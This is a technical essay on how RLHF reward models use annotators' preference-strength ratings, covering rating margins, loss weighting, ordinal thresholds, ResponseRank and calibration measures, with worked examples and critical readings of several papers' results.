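Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. They labelled over a million pairs for helpfulness and safety. For the helpfulness model, Touvron and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with two versions that include a margin m based on the rating. The small schedule set m to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, in that order, and the large one set it to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators on held-out pairs.

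| Schedule | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both schedules helped most on the clearest pairs, raising accuracy by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points. On the closest pairs, the large schedule scored 0.7 points lower than the small one, which Touvron and colleagues describe as a drawback of large margins. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. The test set had at most 14,000 pairs, 1,000 held out from each of 14 weekly batches. With that many pairs, an accuracy of 63% is uncertain by about 0.8 points (two standard errors). All three models were tested on the same pairs, so comparisons between them are more precise than that, but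 the 0.7-point drop is still weak evidence of a real effect.

The effect on the scores was more visible. In histograms of test-set rewards, the rating margin pushed scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and the large schedule did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

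We can use the equation for contested pairs to estimate how large the shift could be. We treat the accuracies in the first row as the share of annotators who agree with the model at each rating level, and assume the network gives all pairs at one level the same margin.

| Rating | Annotators who agree | Margin, no schedule | Margin, small schedule | Margin, large schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
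| Better | 67% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Slightly better | 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the large schedule, σ(Δ) for the top rating level would be 98%, although annotators agree with only 79% of the orderings. A real network isn't given the rating of a new pair, so it can reproduce this pattern only as far as the clarity of the preference can be inferred from the text. The calculation may still explain why scores spread out. Near an even split, a rating margin multiplies the fitted margin by (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3, so few of the strongly rated pairs keep small margins.

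As Llama 2-Chat improved, its responses became harder to tell apart, and the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" rose sharply from batch to batch. With a fixed margin schedule, this lowered the average m. Two reward models trained on different batches could therefore have different scales, even with identical losses and training times.

Touvron and colleagues based their claim that their reward models were well calibrated on a plot of average reward against human ratings. Three people rated each response on a seven-point scale. The plot supports using a single reward as a rough measure of quality, but it does not test whether σ(Δ) matches how often people choose one response over another.

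A year later Meta dropped the rating margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but publishes no numbers. The explanation is plausible, because with more labels a network can learn from choices alone that some kinds of improvement win more reliably than others, and a rating on each pair then adds less. But Meta may have judged the margin only by accuracy, and the case for ratings on unanimous pairs does not depend on accuracy.

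Meta's annotators still rated the strength of their preferences for Llama 3, but the developers kept only pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This filtering is equivalent to weighting the loss by 1 or 0, so it also changes what a margin means. Suppose 70% of annotators choose a, and half of them rate the choice strongly enough to keep, while only a tenth of those who choose b do. The kept labels for a are then 35% of all labels and those for b are 3%, so the margin rises from 0.85 to 2.5. The reward model then predicts the choices of people with clear preferences and overestimates how many people overall would choose a.

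### Comparisons between losses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares all three uses of a pair (ordinary loss, rating margin and loss weighting) on the same data. Three to five annotators rated each pair from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Their raw agreement on direction and strength was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, averaged and rounded them, and removed pairs with widely spread ratings or an average near zero. This raised the kappa to 0.88 and left 6,766 training pairs with strengths of 1, 2 or 3, which served directly as m or w. Because the cleaning selects for agreement, the kappa of 0.88 is weak evidence of how reliably a new annotator would rate strength.

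They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Rating margin | 91.5% | 98.0% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Loss weighting | 92.7% | 97.8% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |

Loss weighting scored highest overall. It also did best when training started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, reaching 93.7% against 93.0% for the rating margin and 92.7% for the ordinary loss. The starting model scored 93.0%, so only loss weighting improved on it. The paper suggests that loss weighting uses the strength ratings most effectively. It also notes that using a rating margin assumes a gap of at least m between the two rewards, while weighting the loss does not. Similarly, in the derivations above, equal rating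 margins on both sides inflate the log-odds, while equal weights leave them unchanged.

The evidence is suggestive at most. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so each overall figure is uncertain by about one point, and each came from a single reported run. The researchers also applied the same three ideas to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, with error bars of nearly 3 points, so the results were too close to separate.

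RewardBench also tests only the order of responses. After a further step of weight extrapolation, the best model's rewards on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Although the loss used strength ratings, the resulting rewards could not be read as strength ratings.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider set of losses on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 80,000 pairs. Their margins were the same for every pair, so the experiment tests whether forcing the two responses' rewards further apart helps, but doesn't directly test the use of ratings. The table gives four of the losses, the margin each would fit to a pair with a 70% preference, and the average RewardBench score.

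| Loss | Formula | Margin at 70% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(Δ) | 0.85 | 93.8% |
| With a temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | 0.85·T | 93.7% |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | m | 93.3% |
| Squared error | (Δ − m)² | 0.4·m | 92.3% |

The hinge loss fits the same margin, m, to every pair with a clear majority, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. The squared error fits a margin proportional to the majority's lead. Both margins are in units set by m, not in log-odds. Three other variants that kept the pairwise comparison scored between 92.9% and 93.6%, while one that classified each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected" scored 87.6%.

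Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary loss is best overall, but its lead over most alternatives is too small to support a ranking. The version with a temperature is a useful comparison because dividing Δ by a constant changes the scale of the rewards and the size of the updates but not which order fits best. It still scored 1.5 points lower on the chat category. Removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts might have overlapped with the benchmark, and retraining, raised the ordinary model's score from 93.8% to 94.3%, a change as large as the gap between the ordinary loss and the hinge. These results better support the conclusion that several losses with entirely different units order responses about equally well.

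### Margins from a model

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) cites the expense of human ratings as a reason to set each pair's margin from the reward model's own confidence. Several other methods also take strength ratings from a model. It matters how independent that model is of the one being trained.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, or MMPO, uses a separate judge. GPT-4 had scored each response in the UltraFeedback dataset from 1 to 10, and MMPO turns the difference m between two scores into a soft label with the target

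q = σ(γ·m),

so the fitted margin for a consistently labelled pair is γ·m. The constant γ is the inverse of the noise scale, 1/s. In the paper's illustration, a poem with a score of 10 gets a target of 0.95 against one with a score of 1, and 0.7 against one with a score of 7, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.3. Using one γ everywhere assumes that a difference of 3 points is equally reliable for a poem and a proof. The researchers also used votes on Reddit answers as scores. There the assumption is harder to defend, because a popular thread can produce a gap of hundreds of votes where a quiet one produces a gap of three.

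They chose γ by accuracy on validation pairs. Accuracy ignores scale, so the γ that gives the best ordering may not give correct probabilities. In most of their experiments, they trained language models with DPO and compared the rewards implied by the trained models. On RewardBench, MMPO raised the average for a 7-billion-parameter model from 73.0% to 75.6%, with a large gain in reasoning and a loss of 2.6 points in safety. The gain may come from GPT-4's finer judgements, from softer labels in general, or both. Lin and colleagues separated those two explanations by shuffling soft targets, and attributed nearly all of the effect on margins to scale.

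In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated the strength of each preference from the choices themselves. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, changing only the order of the pairs, and for each pair averaged the ten margins (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's). The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the rejected response received the higher reward on average even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

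The researchers compared the original labels on validation pairs with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average margins, 54.4% of 500 pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. This check from outside the ensemble shows that the averages can identify doubtful labels. It doesn't show that they measure strength of preference, because an ensemble can predict a preference with high confidence even when the difference is trivial.

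They then used each average as the rating margin of its pair in training a new reward model. (The printed formula subtracts it outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect, but the description matches −log σ(Δ − m).) Such a margin behaves differently from a human rating. An annotator who picks b and calls it "significantly better" supplies a positive m, whereas an ensemble that favours a by 2 gives m = 2 when the label says a and m = −2 when it says b. Write Δ₀ for the ensemble's margin of a over b. The expected loss becomes

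−p·log σ(Δ − Δ₀) − (1 − p)·log σ(Δ₀ − Δ),

which is the ordinary loss with Δ − Δ₀ in place of Δ. Its minimum is at

Δ = Δ₀ + log(p/(1 − p)).

If the ensemble was already calibrated, Δ₀ equals the log-odds, and the new model's margin is exactly twice what it should be because training counts the same labels again as new evidence. A 70% preference becomes a prediction of 84%. Using the new model's margins to train a third model would repeat the error and raise the prediction to 93%.

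Doubling every margin leaves the order of responses unchanged, so any gain in accuracy must come from something other than scale. One source is the averaging, which removes some of the random error of a single training run before one network learns from the result. Another is that negative margins reduce the effect of suspicious labels. For one pair about how to study for a test, the ensemble's average margin was −5.86. At the start of training, when Δ is near zero, a label with that margin has 0.3% of the maximum effect on the weights.

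Wang and colleagues report that adding the margin to all the data improved performance. But with the margin alone, as with the ordinary loss, accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, and it fluctuated on validation sets that GPT-4 had relabelled or cleaned. Combining the margin with flipped or softened labels for suspicious pairs gave steadier results. Flipping makes the method more circular, because once every label agrees with the ensemble, no labels remain as evidence against it. If 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, flipping makes every label favour that response, and the pair's margin no longer has a finite optimum.

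Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, went a step further and took the margin from the network in training. Their system, which is unrelated to the similarly named CHARM correction by Zhu and colleagues, scores the replies of language models that play characters from films and novels. The reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and the Act-Adaptive Margin of a pair is

M = (language-modelling loss on the rejected reply) − (language-modelling loss on the chosen reply).

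Each loss is minus the log-probability of the reply, so M measures how much more likely the network is to write the chosen reply than the rejected one. The idea is that a network good at playing a character should assign higher probability to good replies. The network then trains on −log σ(Δ − M), plus a term that preserves its ability to write in character. An implementation has to treat M as a constant when computing the gradient of the first term. Otherwise the network could lower that term by making the chosen reply less likely.

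M also changes sign when the label does, so the previous result applies, and the fitted margin is M plus the log-odds of the choices. If annotators are evenly split between two replies, the reward model will still favour the one with the higher probability under the network, by M points. M can be large because the language-modelling loss, as printed, sums over all the tokens in a reply. At an average loss of 1 per token, a rejected reply that is 20 tokens longer than the chosen one adds 20 to M. Averaging over tokens would remove most of this effect and make M much smaller, so the unit is again a design choice.

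The system also uses M to select new training data. A first reward model, trained on several thousand expert-labelled pairs, scores a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples. For each pair, the developers add M to the gap between the two rewards, accept pairs above a high threshold, rewrite those below a low one, and retrain. But training has already added M to that gap. A pair can therefore enter the training set mainly because the network assigns one reply a higher likelihood, and retraining on that pair then pushes the next version of the network to prefer the same reply.

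*ChARM* reports a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in ranking replies. That figure covers the whole method, including the additional data and rewritten replies, so it does not isolate the effect of the margin. Comparing M with strength ratings from people who did not contribute to the training data would show whether M measures how much better a reply is or only how familiar the reply is to the network.

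## Models that learn preference strength from data

Developers who set rating margins by hand pick the numbers for "slightly better" and "significantly better". The ratings contain evidence about how far apart those numbers should be. For example, if annotators judging the same pair often split between the two labels, the labels must cover margins that are close together relative to the noise in the annotators' judgments.

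### Thresholds on the margin axis

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate these numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model places thresholds along the axis of reward margins. An annotator perceives the margin Δ plus some logistic noise, and gives the rating whose interval contains the result. With five possible ratings there are four thresholds, −ζ₂, −ζ₁, ζ₁ and ζ₂. The probability that a rating lands above a threshold ζ is σ(Δ − ζ), so

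P("slightly better") = σ(Δ − ζ₁) − σ(Δ − ζ₂).

The table gives the probability of each rating when ζ₁ = 0.5 and ζ₂ = 1.5.

| Margin Δ | Significantly worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 6% | 9% | 18% | 24% | 43% |
| 2.4 | 2% | 3% | 8% | 16% | 71% |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed rating, and training adjusts the network and the thresholds together. With two ratings and one threshold at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Δ also has the same unit as in the Bradley–Terry model, since raising Δ by 1 raises the log-odds of passing any threshold by 1.

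For the highest rating, the loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ₂), the same as the loss with a hand-set rating margin of m = ζ₂. The intervals for the lower ratings also have an upper end, so if everyone rates a pair "slightly better" and the thresholds stay fixed, the best margin is the midpoint of the interval, 1.0. The Llama 2 loss would keep increasing that margin. Ordinal regression can therefore keep the margin modest for the corrected spelling mistake while the margin for the corrected medical advice, which everyone rates "significantly better", keeps rising.

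It also gives some weight to a minority with strong feelings. In the earlier joke example, with four mild preferences for the joke and one strong objection, the thresholds above give a fitted margin of 0.52 in favour of the joke, compared with 1.39 for the ordinary loss. At a margin of zero, each strong objection has about 1.9 times as much effect on the margin as each mild preference, so the order would reverse if more than 35% of people objected strongly and the rest mildly preferred the joke.

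Afsharrad and colleagues also tried a version in which the thresholds for "better" and "worse" need not be symmetric. Unequal thresholds can only describe an effect of the order in which the responses appear, like the intercept in Platt scaling, because calling the first response slightly better is the same judgement as calling the second slightly worse. They therefore cannot capture a possible tendency to criticise more readily than to praise, which was the team's reason for trying them. The symmetric version scored higher in 10 of 12 benchmark comparisons.

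### Scaling rewards and thresholds together

Learning the thresholds brings back the problem of separable data. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training margin lies inside the interval for its rating, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the number grows. For example, a pair rated "slightly better" might have a margin of 1.0, between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5. The model gives that rating a probability of 24%. Doubling the margin and thresholds raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 99%.

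To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. In a test without this penalty, the thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, both levelled off, and the rewards were slightly smaller at λ = 1.

The size of a margin therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of λ. A margin of 1.2 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the threshold for "significantly better" is 1.5 or 0.8. Many repeated ratings of each pair would reduce this dependence, because disagreement between annotators ties the thresholds and margins to the size of the noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With about one rating per pair and a large network, the penalty does much to set the scale of the thresholds and margins.

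The penalty doesn't ensure a finite optimum in general, contrary to the paper's claim. The highest rating has no upper threshold, so a larger margin on a pair rated "significantly better" always lowers the loss, even with the thresholds fixed. If the network can raise those margins without changing the others, they can still grow without limit.

### How well the thresholds predict ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether joint training matters by training three other reward models with hand-set losses, freezing them, and then fitting thresholds to their margins. They then predicted the ratings of 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3.

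| Reward model | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Rating margin, thresholds added | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Loss weighting, thresholds added | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

Guessing at random among seven levels would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the three comparison models did very badly. Part of the reason may be that the researchers fitted the added thresholds to the training pairs, whose margins after five epochs can be quite different from those on new pairs. On the training pairs, the rating-margin model came within one level 78% of the time. The comparison would have been fairer with thresholds fitted to held-out pairs and with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model included. The experiment shows that joint training works better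 than this way of adding thresholds, but it doesn't show that the other models' margins lack information about preference strength.

The paper also reports about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level on validation data for a model trained on a different dataset, HelpSteer3. The researchers used validation accuracy to choose the checkpoint. The HelpSteer2 test figures are the safer guide to accuracy on new pairs.

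Exact accuracy also depends on the prediction rule. One rule picks the rating whose interval contains the margin, and another picks the most probable rating. The two can disagree when the intervals are narrow, although the paper treats them as equivalent. In the earlier table, a margin of 1.2 lies in the interval for "slightly better", but the most probable rating is "significantly better".

On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 433 pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282. A change of scale cannot affect these counts, so they are evidence that the ordinal model orders pairs better, though each count comes from a single training run. Among the wrongly ordered pairs, the average margin fell from 3.827 to 0.501, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of mistakes and a sign of better calibration. However, their appendix compares raw margins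 without putting the two models on a common scale. Only one model had a penalty that restrains its rewards, so much of the reduction could come from a difference in scale.

The extremes of the two distributions support the same conclusion. The largest wrong margin was about 20 for the Bradley–Terry model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, about five times the average in both cases. Dividing each model's margins by their average size, or by a fitted temperature, would show how much of the improvement remains. A developer who uses raw margins as log-odds still benefits from the smaller errors, but a temperature might have provided the same benefit.

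Learning the thresholds spares developers from choosing m by hand, but it doesn't reliably produce a more accurate ranking. Across three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, the mirrored ordinal model was more accurate than the best of the three hand-set losses in 7 of 12 cases, with differences ranging from 4 points better to 4 points worse.

### Why comparing preferences can fix a scale

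Annotators can rate the strength of each preference, or they can judge which of two preferences is stronger without rating either one. Such comparisons, called second-order preferences, can determine much more than the order of the responses.

Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, and finds the two preferences equally strong. Then b lies halfway between a and c in utility. Finding a response halfway between a and b, and another halfway between b and c, divides the range into smaller equal steps. This can be repeated until the steps are as small as necessary, and the distance between any two responses is the number of steps between them. This method determines the utilities up to a positive linear transformation without assuming a logistic curve, because only the zero point and the length of a step can be chosen freely.

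*ResponseRank* takes this result from a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet and lists its conditions. The strength judgements must reflect the true order of utility differences. The set of responses must be rich enough to contain approximate midpoints, and differences must add consistently along a chain. Finally, enough small differences must add up to any large one. Someone who thinks no number of spelling corrections could equal the removal of dangerous medical advice rejects this last condition, so no ordinary utility scale can represent their preferences.

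Rewards for different prompts can share one unit only if people compare preferences across prompts, such as an improvement in a poem with an improvement in a proof. Otherwise, each prompt has its own unit. Even with a shared unit, each prompt keeps its own offset, because every judgement concerns differences between responses to the same prompt.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* builds such rankings from signals that developers may already have, such as how long an annotator took to choose. It first groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator. It then sorts each group from strongest to weakest preference and adds an artificial last item with a score of zero. Training adjusts the reward margins to make these rankings probable under the Plackett–Luce model.

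Take a group of two comparisons, and let Δ₁ be the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one in the stronger comparison and Δ₂ the same margin in the weaker. The probability of the ranking is

e^Δ₁/(e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂/(e^Δ₂ + 1).

If Δ₁ is 1.7 and Δ₂ is 0.5, this likelihood is 42%. Swapping the two margins lowers it to 17%, although the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood of the two choices is 53% either way. Because of the item with a score of zero, the loss also rewards predicting the direction of each choice correctly. For a group with only one comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix pairs with and without strength information.

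The resulting margins are not calibrated log-odds, because they are fitted to both choices and rankings. Even a random ranking shrinks them. If annotators prefer the favoured response 77% of the time in each of two pairs, and the order of the pairs within the group is random, the best shared margin is about 0.78 instead of 1.2. This shrinkage may help explain why the researchers found that random rankings reduced overfitting. When the model reproduces every ranking correctly, multiplying all the margins by a number above 1 makes every ranking more probable, so the scale again has no upper limit if the data are separable.

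In synthetic tests with simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the training data to match a Bradley–Terry model. The full training set had only 50 pairs, so these percentages are weak evidence about datasets of ordinary size. With all 50 pairs, the method raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8% under one simulation of human choice and from 76.3% to 77.7% under a noisier one. Ranking all the simulated annotators together, despite their different speeds, gave an accuracy of about 70%, which is worse than ignoring response times.

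The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. The table shows RewardBench 2 scores averaged over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

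Response time did no better than a random ranking. For a typical annotator, it had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. The recorded time also included writing justifications and answering other questions about each pair. The theory that links response speed to preference strength may still hold for simple choices.

Agreement worked best, and matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model learned from one, so the method didn't save labour. A fairer comparison is with a Bradley–Terry model that used the same agreement scores as soft labels. That model gained only 0.5 points over the ordinary version, while the ranking method gained 3.0, so the form of the loss seems to matter as well as the additional labels.

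A small experiment with simulated driving offers weak evidence that better margins can help even when a reward model orders outcomes no more accurately. On a task of merging into traffic, ResponseRank and Bradley–Terry reward models ordered pairs about equally well (84.3% and 84.5%), but the driver trained on ResponseRank's rewards averaged 12.1 points, against 11.6 for Bradley–Terry. The experiment had only five runs, and its strength signal came from the true scores, which developers would not have for human preferences.

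### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking labellers directly which of two preferences, possibly about different prompts, is stronger. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that builds numerical scales from qualitative judgements about differences in attractiveness.

If Δₛ is the margin of the stronger preference and Δ_w that of the weaker, the loss is

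−log σ(Δₛ − Δ_w),

with Δ_w treated as a constant when computing the gradient, so that training cannot lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The weaker margin acts as a rating margin for the stronger one, but the current model supplies it instead of a designer.

Treating Δ_w as a constant also means that each judgement can only increase a margin. The margin for a stronger preference rises above the margin for a weaker one, then serves as the constant for a still stronger one. Chittepu and colleagues found that margins grew without bound and made training unstable, so they clipped Δ_w between zero and a maximum the developer chooses, which then helps set the reward scale.

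How often each preference appears as the stronger one also matters, because one that never does receives no training. Chittepu and colleagues compared two sampling methods. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so a preference weaker than 90% of the others is the stronger one in only a tenth of its comparisons. Iterative sampling matches each preference with two weaker ones, which gives mild preferences as much training as strong ones.

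They tested the method by training language models with DPO on UltraFeedback, deriving the second-order labels from scores given by other language models. With a 3-billion-parameter model, iterative sampling gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Random sampling gave lower accuracy, but its margins correlated best with the differences in score, and the model trained with it wrote better responses. When a language model made the second-order judgements directly, only the quality of the responses improved. No human labellers took part, so it remains untested whether people can make these judgements consistently.

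### Measuring strength apart from scale

Accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned preference strength, and calibration error mixes strength with other things. *ResponseRank* proposes the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) for this purpose. For random pairs of responses, it is the ordinary correlation between the size of the true utility difference and the size of the predicted one:

PDC = Corr(|u(a) − u(b)|, |r(a) − r(b)|).

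A value of 1 means that predicted distances increase exactly linearly with true distances, and 0 means that the two are uncorrelated. Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change this value.

If three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, its PDC is 1. But its predicted preferences are 88%, 98% and 99.8%, while the correct ones are 73%, 88% and 95%, an average error of 10 percentage points. Dividing the margins by a temperature of 2 would remove the error without changing the PDC. A model can also be well calibrated on average and have a PDC near zero. This happens if its margins are all close to 1.2, it orders 77% of pairs correctly, and the small variations among its margins are random.

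The measure also ignores direction. Reversing the sign of every reward would reverse the order of every pair without changing the PDC, so the PDC is useful only alongside accuracy. For reward models with a free offset on each prompt, the two responses in a pair should share a prompt. Otherwise, the offsets would affect the distance between their rewards. Pooling such pairs over many prompts tests whether one scale fits all the prompts, because a model whose margins are scaled up on some prompts and down on others gets a lower correlation.

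In the synthetic tests, Bradley–Terry models reached a PDC of 0.50 to 0.53, and ResponseRank reached 0.56 to 0.68. The Bradley–Terry models had therefore learned a fair amount about preference strength from choices alone.

The PDC is hard to use on human data mainly because nobody knows the true utilities. The paper suggests training a Bradley–Terry model on a very large dataset and using its rewards as a substitute. This would test whether another method can recover the same margins from less data, but not whether those margins measure preference strength, because treating the rewards as true utilities means assuming that they do.

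### Rewards as distributions over scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns the ordered levels to individual responses instead of pairs. A language model reads a response and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities it already computes for those digits as its next word. The predicted preference for a over b is the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds a score drawn for b, and training raises the probability of the observed choices. The researchers use the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities, as the response's reward.

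This separates the size of a gap from its reliability. If a always scores 7 and b always scores 6, the average gap is 1 and a wins every time. If a scores 6 or 8 and b scores 5 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would have to give the two pairs different margins.

But choices do not determine the numbers on the scale. In the second case, changing a's 8 to a 9 leaves the preference at 75% but raises the average gap to 1.5. The spacing of the scores has to come from what the language model already associates with the digits, or from additional labels. The researchers use their bad, normal and good labels for this, training the model to put its probability on 1–3 for bad, 4–6 for normal and 7–9 for good.

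They measured calibration on RewardBench by grouping the scores into the same three levels and comparing them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

| Model | Accuracy on quality levels | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on choices | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on choices and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The improvement is large, but the baseline is an ordinary language model rather than a Bradley–Terry reward model with a fitted temperature. The test also concerns response quality, whereas margin calibration concerns how often people choose one response over another. Performance on the two can move in opposite directions, as when adding quality labels improved accuracy on the three levels but slightly lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at ordering RewardBench pairs, from 91.3% to 88.9%.

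### When annotators use the same words differently

One objection to every method that learns from ratings is that one person's "significantly better" is another's "slightly better". Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores, and that relative judgements are more reliable. If a generous annotator says "significantly" whenever the perceived margin exceeds 1, and a strict one only when it exceeds 3, a model with a single threshold will set it somewhere between 1 and 3, which is wrong for both annotators.

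Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method by shifting the ratings of between 25% and 100% of the training pairs by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original ratings, and predictions of the rating level on clean validation pairs barely changed. They conclude that the method is robust to "systematic" shifts in the ratings and that the learned thresholds absorb these biases.

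But each shift was equally likely to go up or down, so the experiment didn't test annotators who are consistently generous or strict. It shows that the method can average out random one-level errors. It is also an easy test of whether the method orders responses correctly, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. When the researchers replaced half of the ratings with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.7%.

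Grouping comparisons by annotator deals more directly with differences in how people use the rating scale. *ResponseRank* compares one person's "clear" preferences only with the same person's "slight" ones, so it doesn't matter where each person draws the line between the two. This loses some information, because about a third of the comparisons had no differently rated comparison from the same annotator and fell back to the Bradley–Terry loss. The gain from using stated strength was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ordinal regression could do something similar by giving each annotator separate thresholds while sharing the rewards, provided each annotator had rated enough pairs.

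Differences between prompts are harder to remove, although ratings could help with unequal noise if the rating words meant the same thing for every prompt. In the earlier example of physics answers and poems, the better response leads by 1 unit of utility in both cases, but the noise scale is 0.5 for physics and 2 for poetry. Suppose annotators say "significantly" whenever they perceive a difference of more than 2 units.

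| Pair | Margin | Threshold for "significantly" | Rated significantly better | Rated significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics answers | 2 | 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Poems | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 18% |

Noise makes strong ratings of the poems more common in both directions. A model with separate thresholds for each kind of prompt could learn from these ratings that the margin is half the threshold in both cases, which means the two improvements are equally large. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single set of thresholds for all prompts, which cannot represent the difference between the two kinds.

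The inference fails if annotators require a larger improvement in a poem before they call it significantly better. If they use that rating only for improvements above 4 units, the threshold for poems becomes 2, and an improvement in a poem looks half as large as an equal one in physics. Grouping by annotator does not help, because the same person can apply different standards to the two tasks. Asking annotators directly which improvement is greater avoids the rating words, but they still have to decide how much better a poem must be to match a given improvement in a physics explanation.
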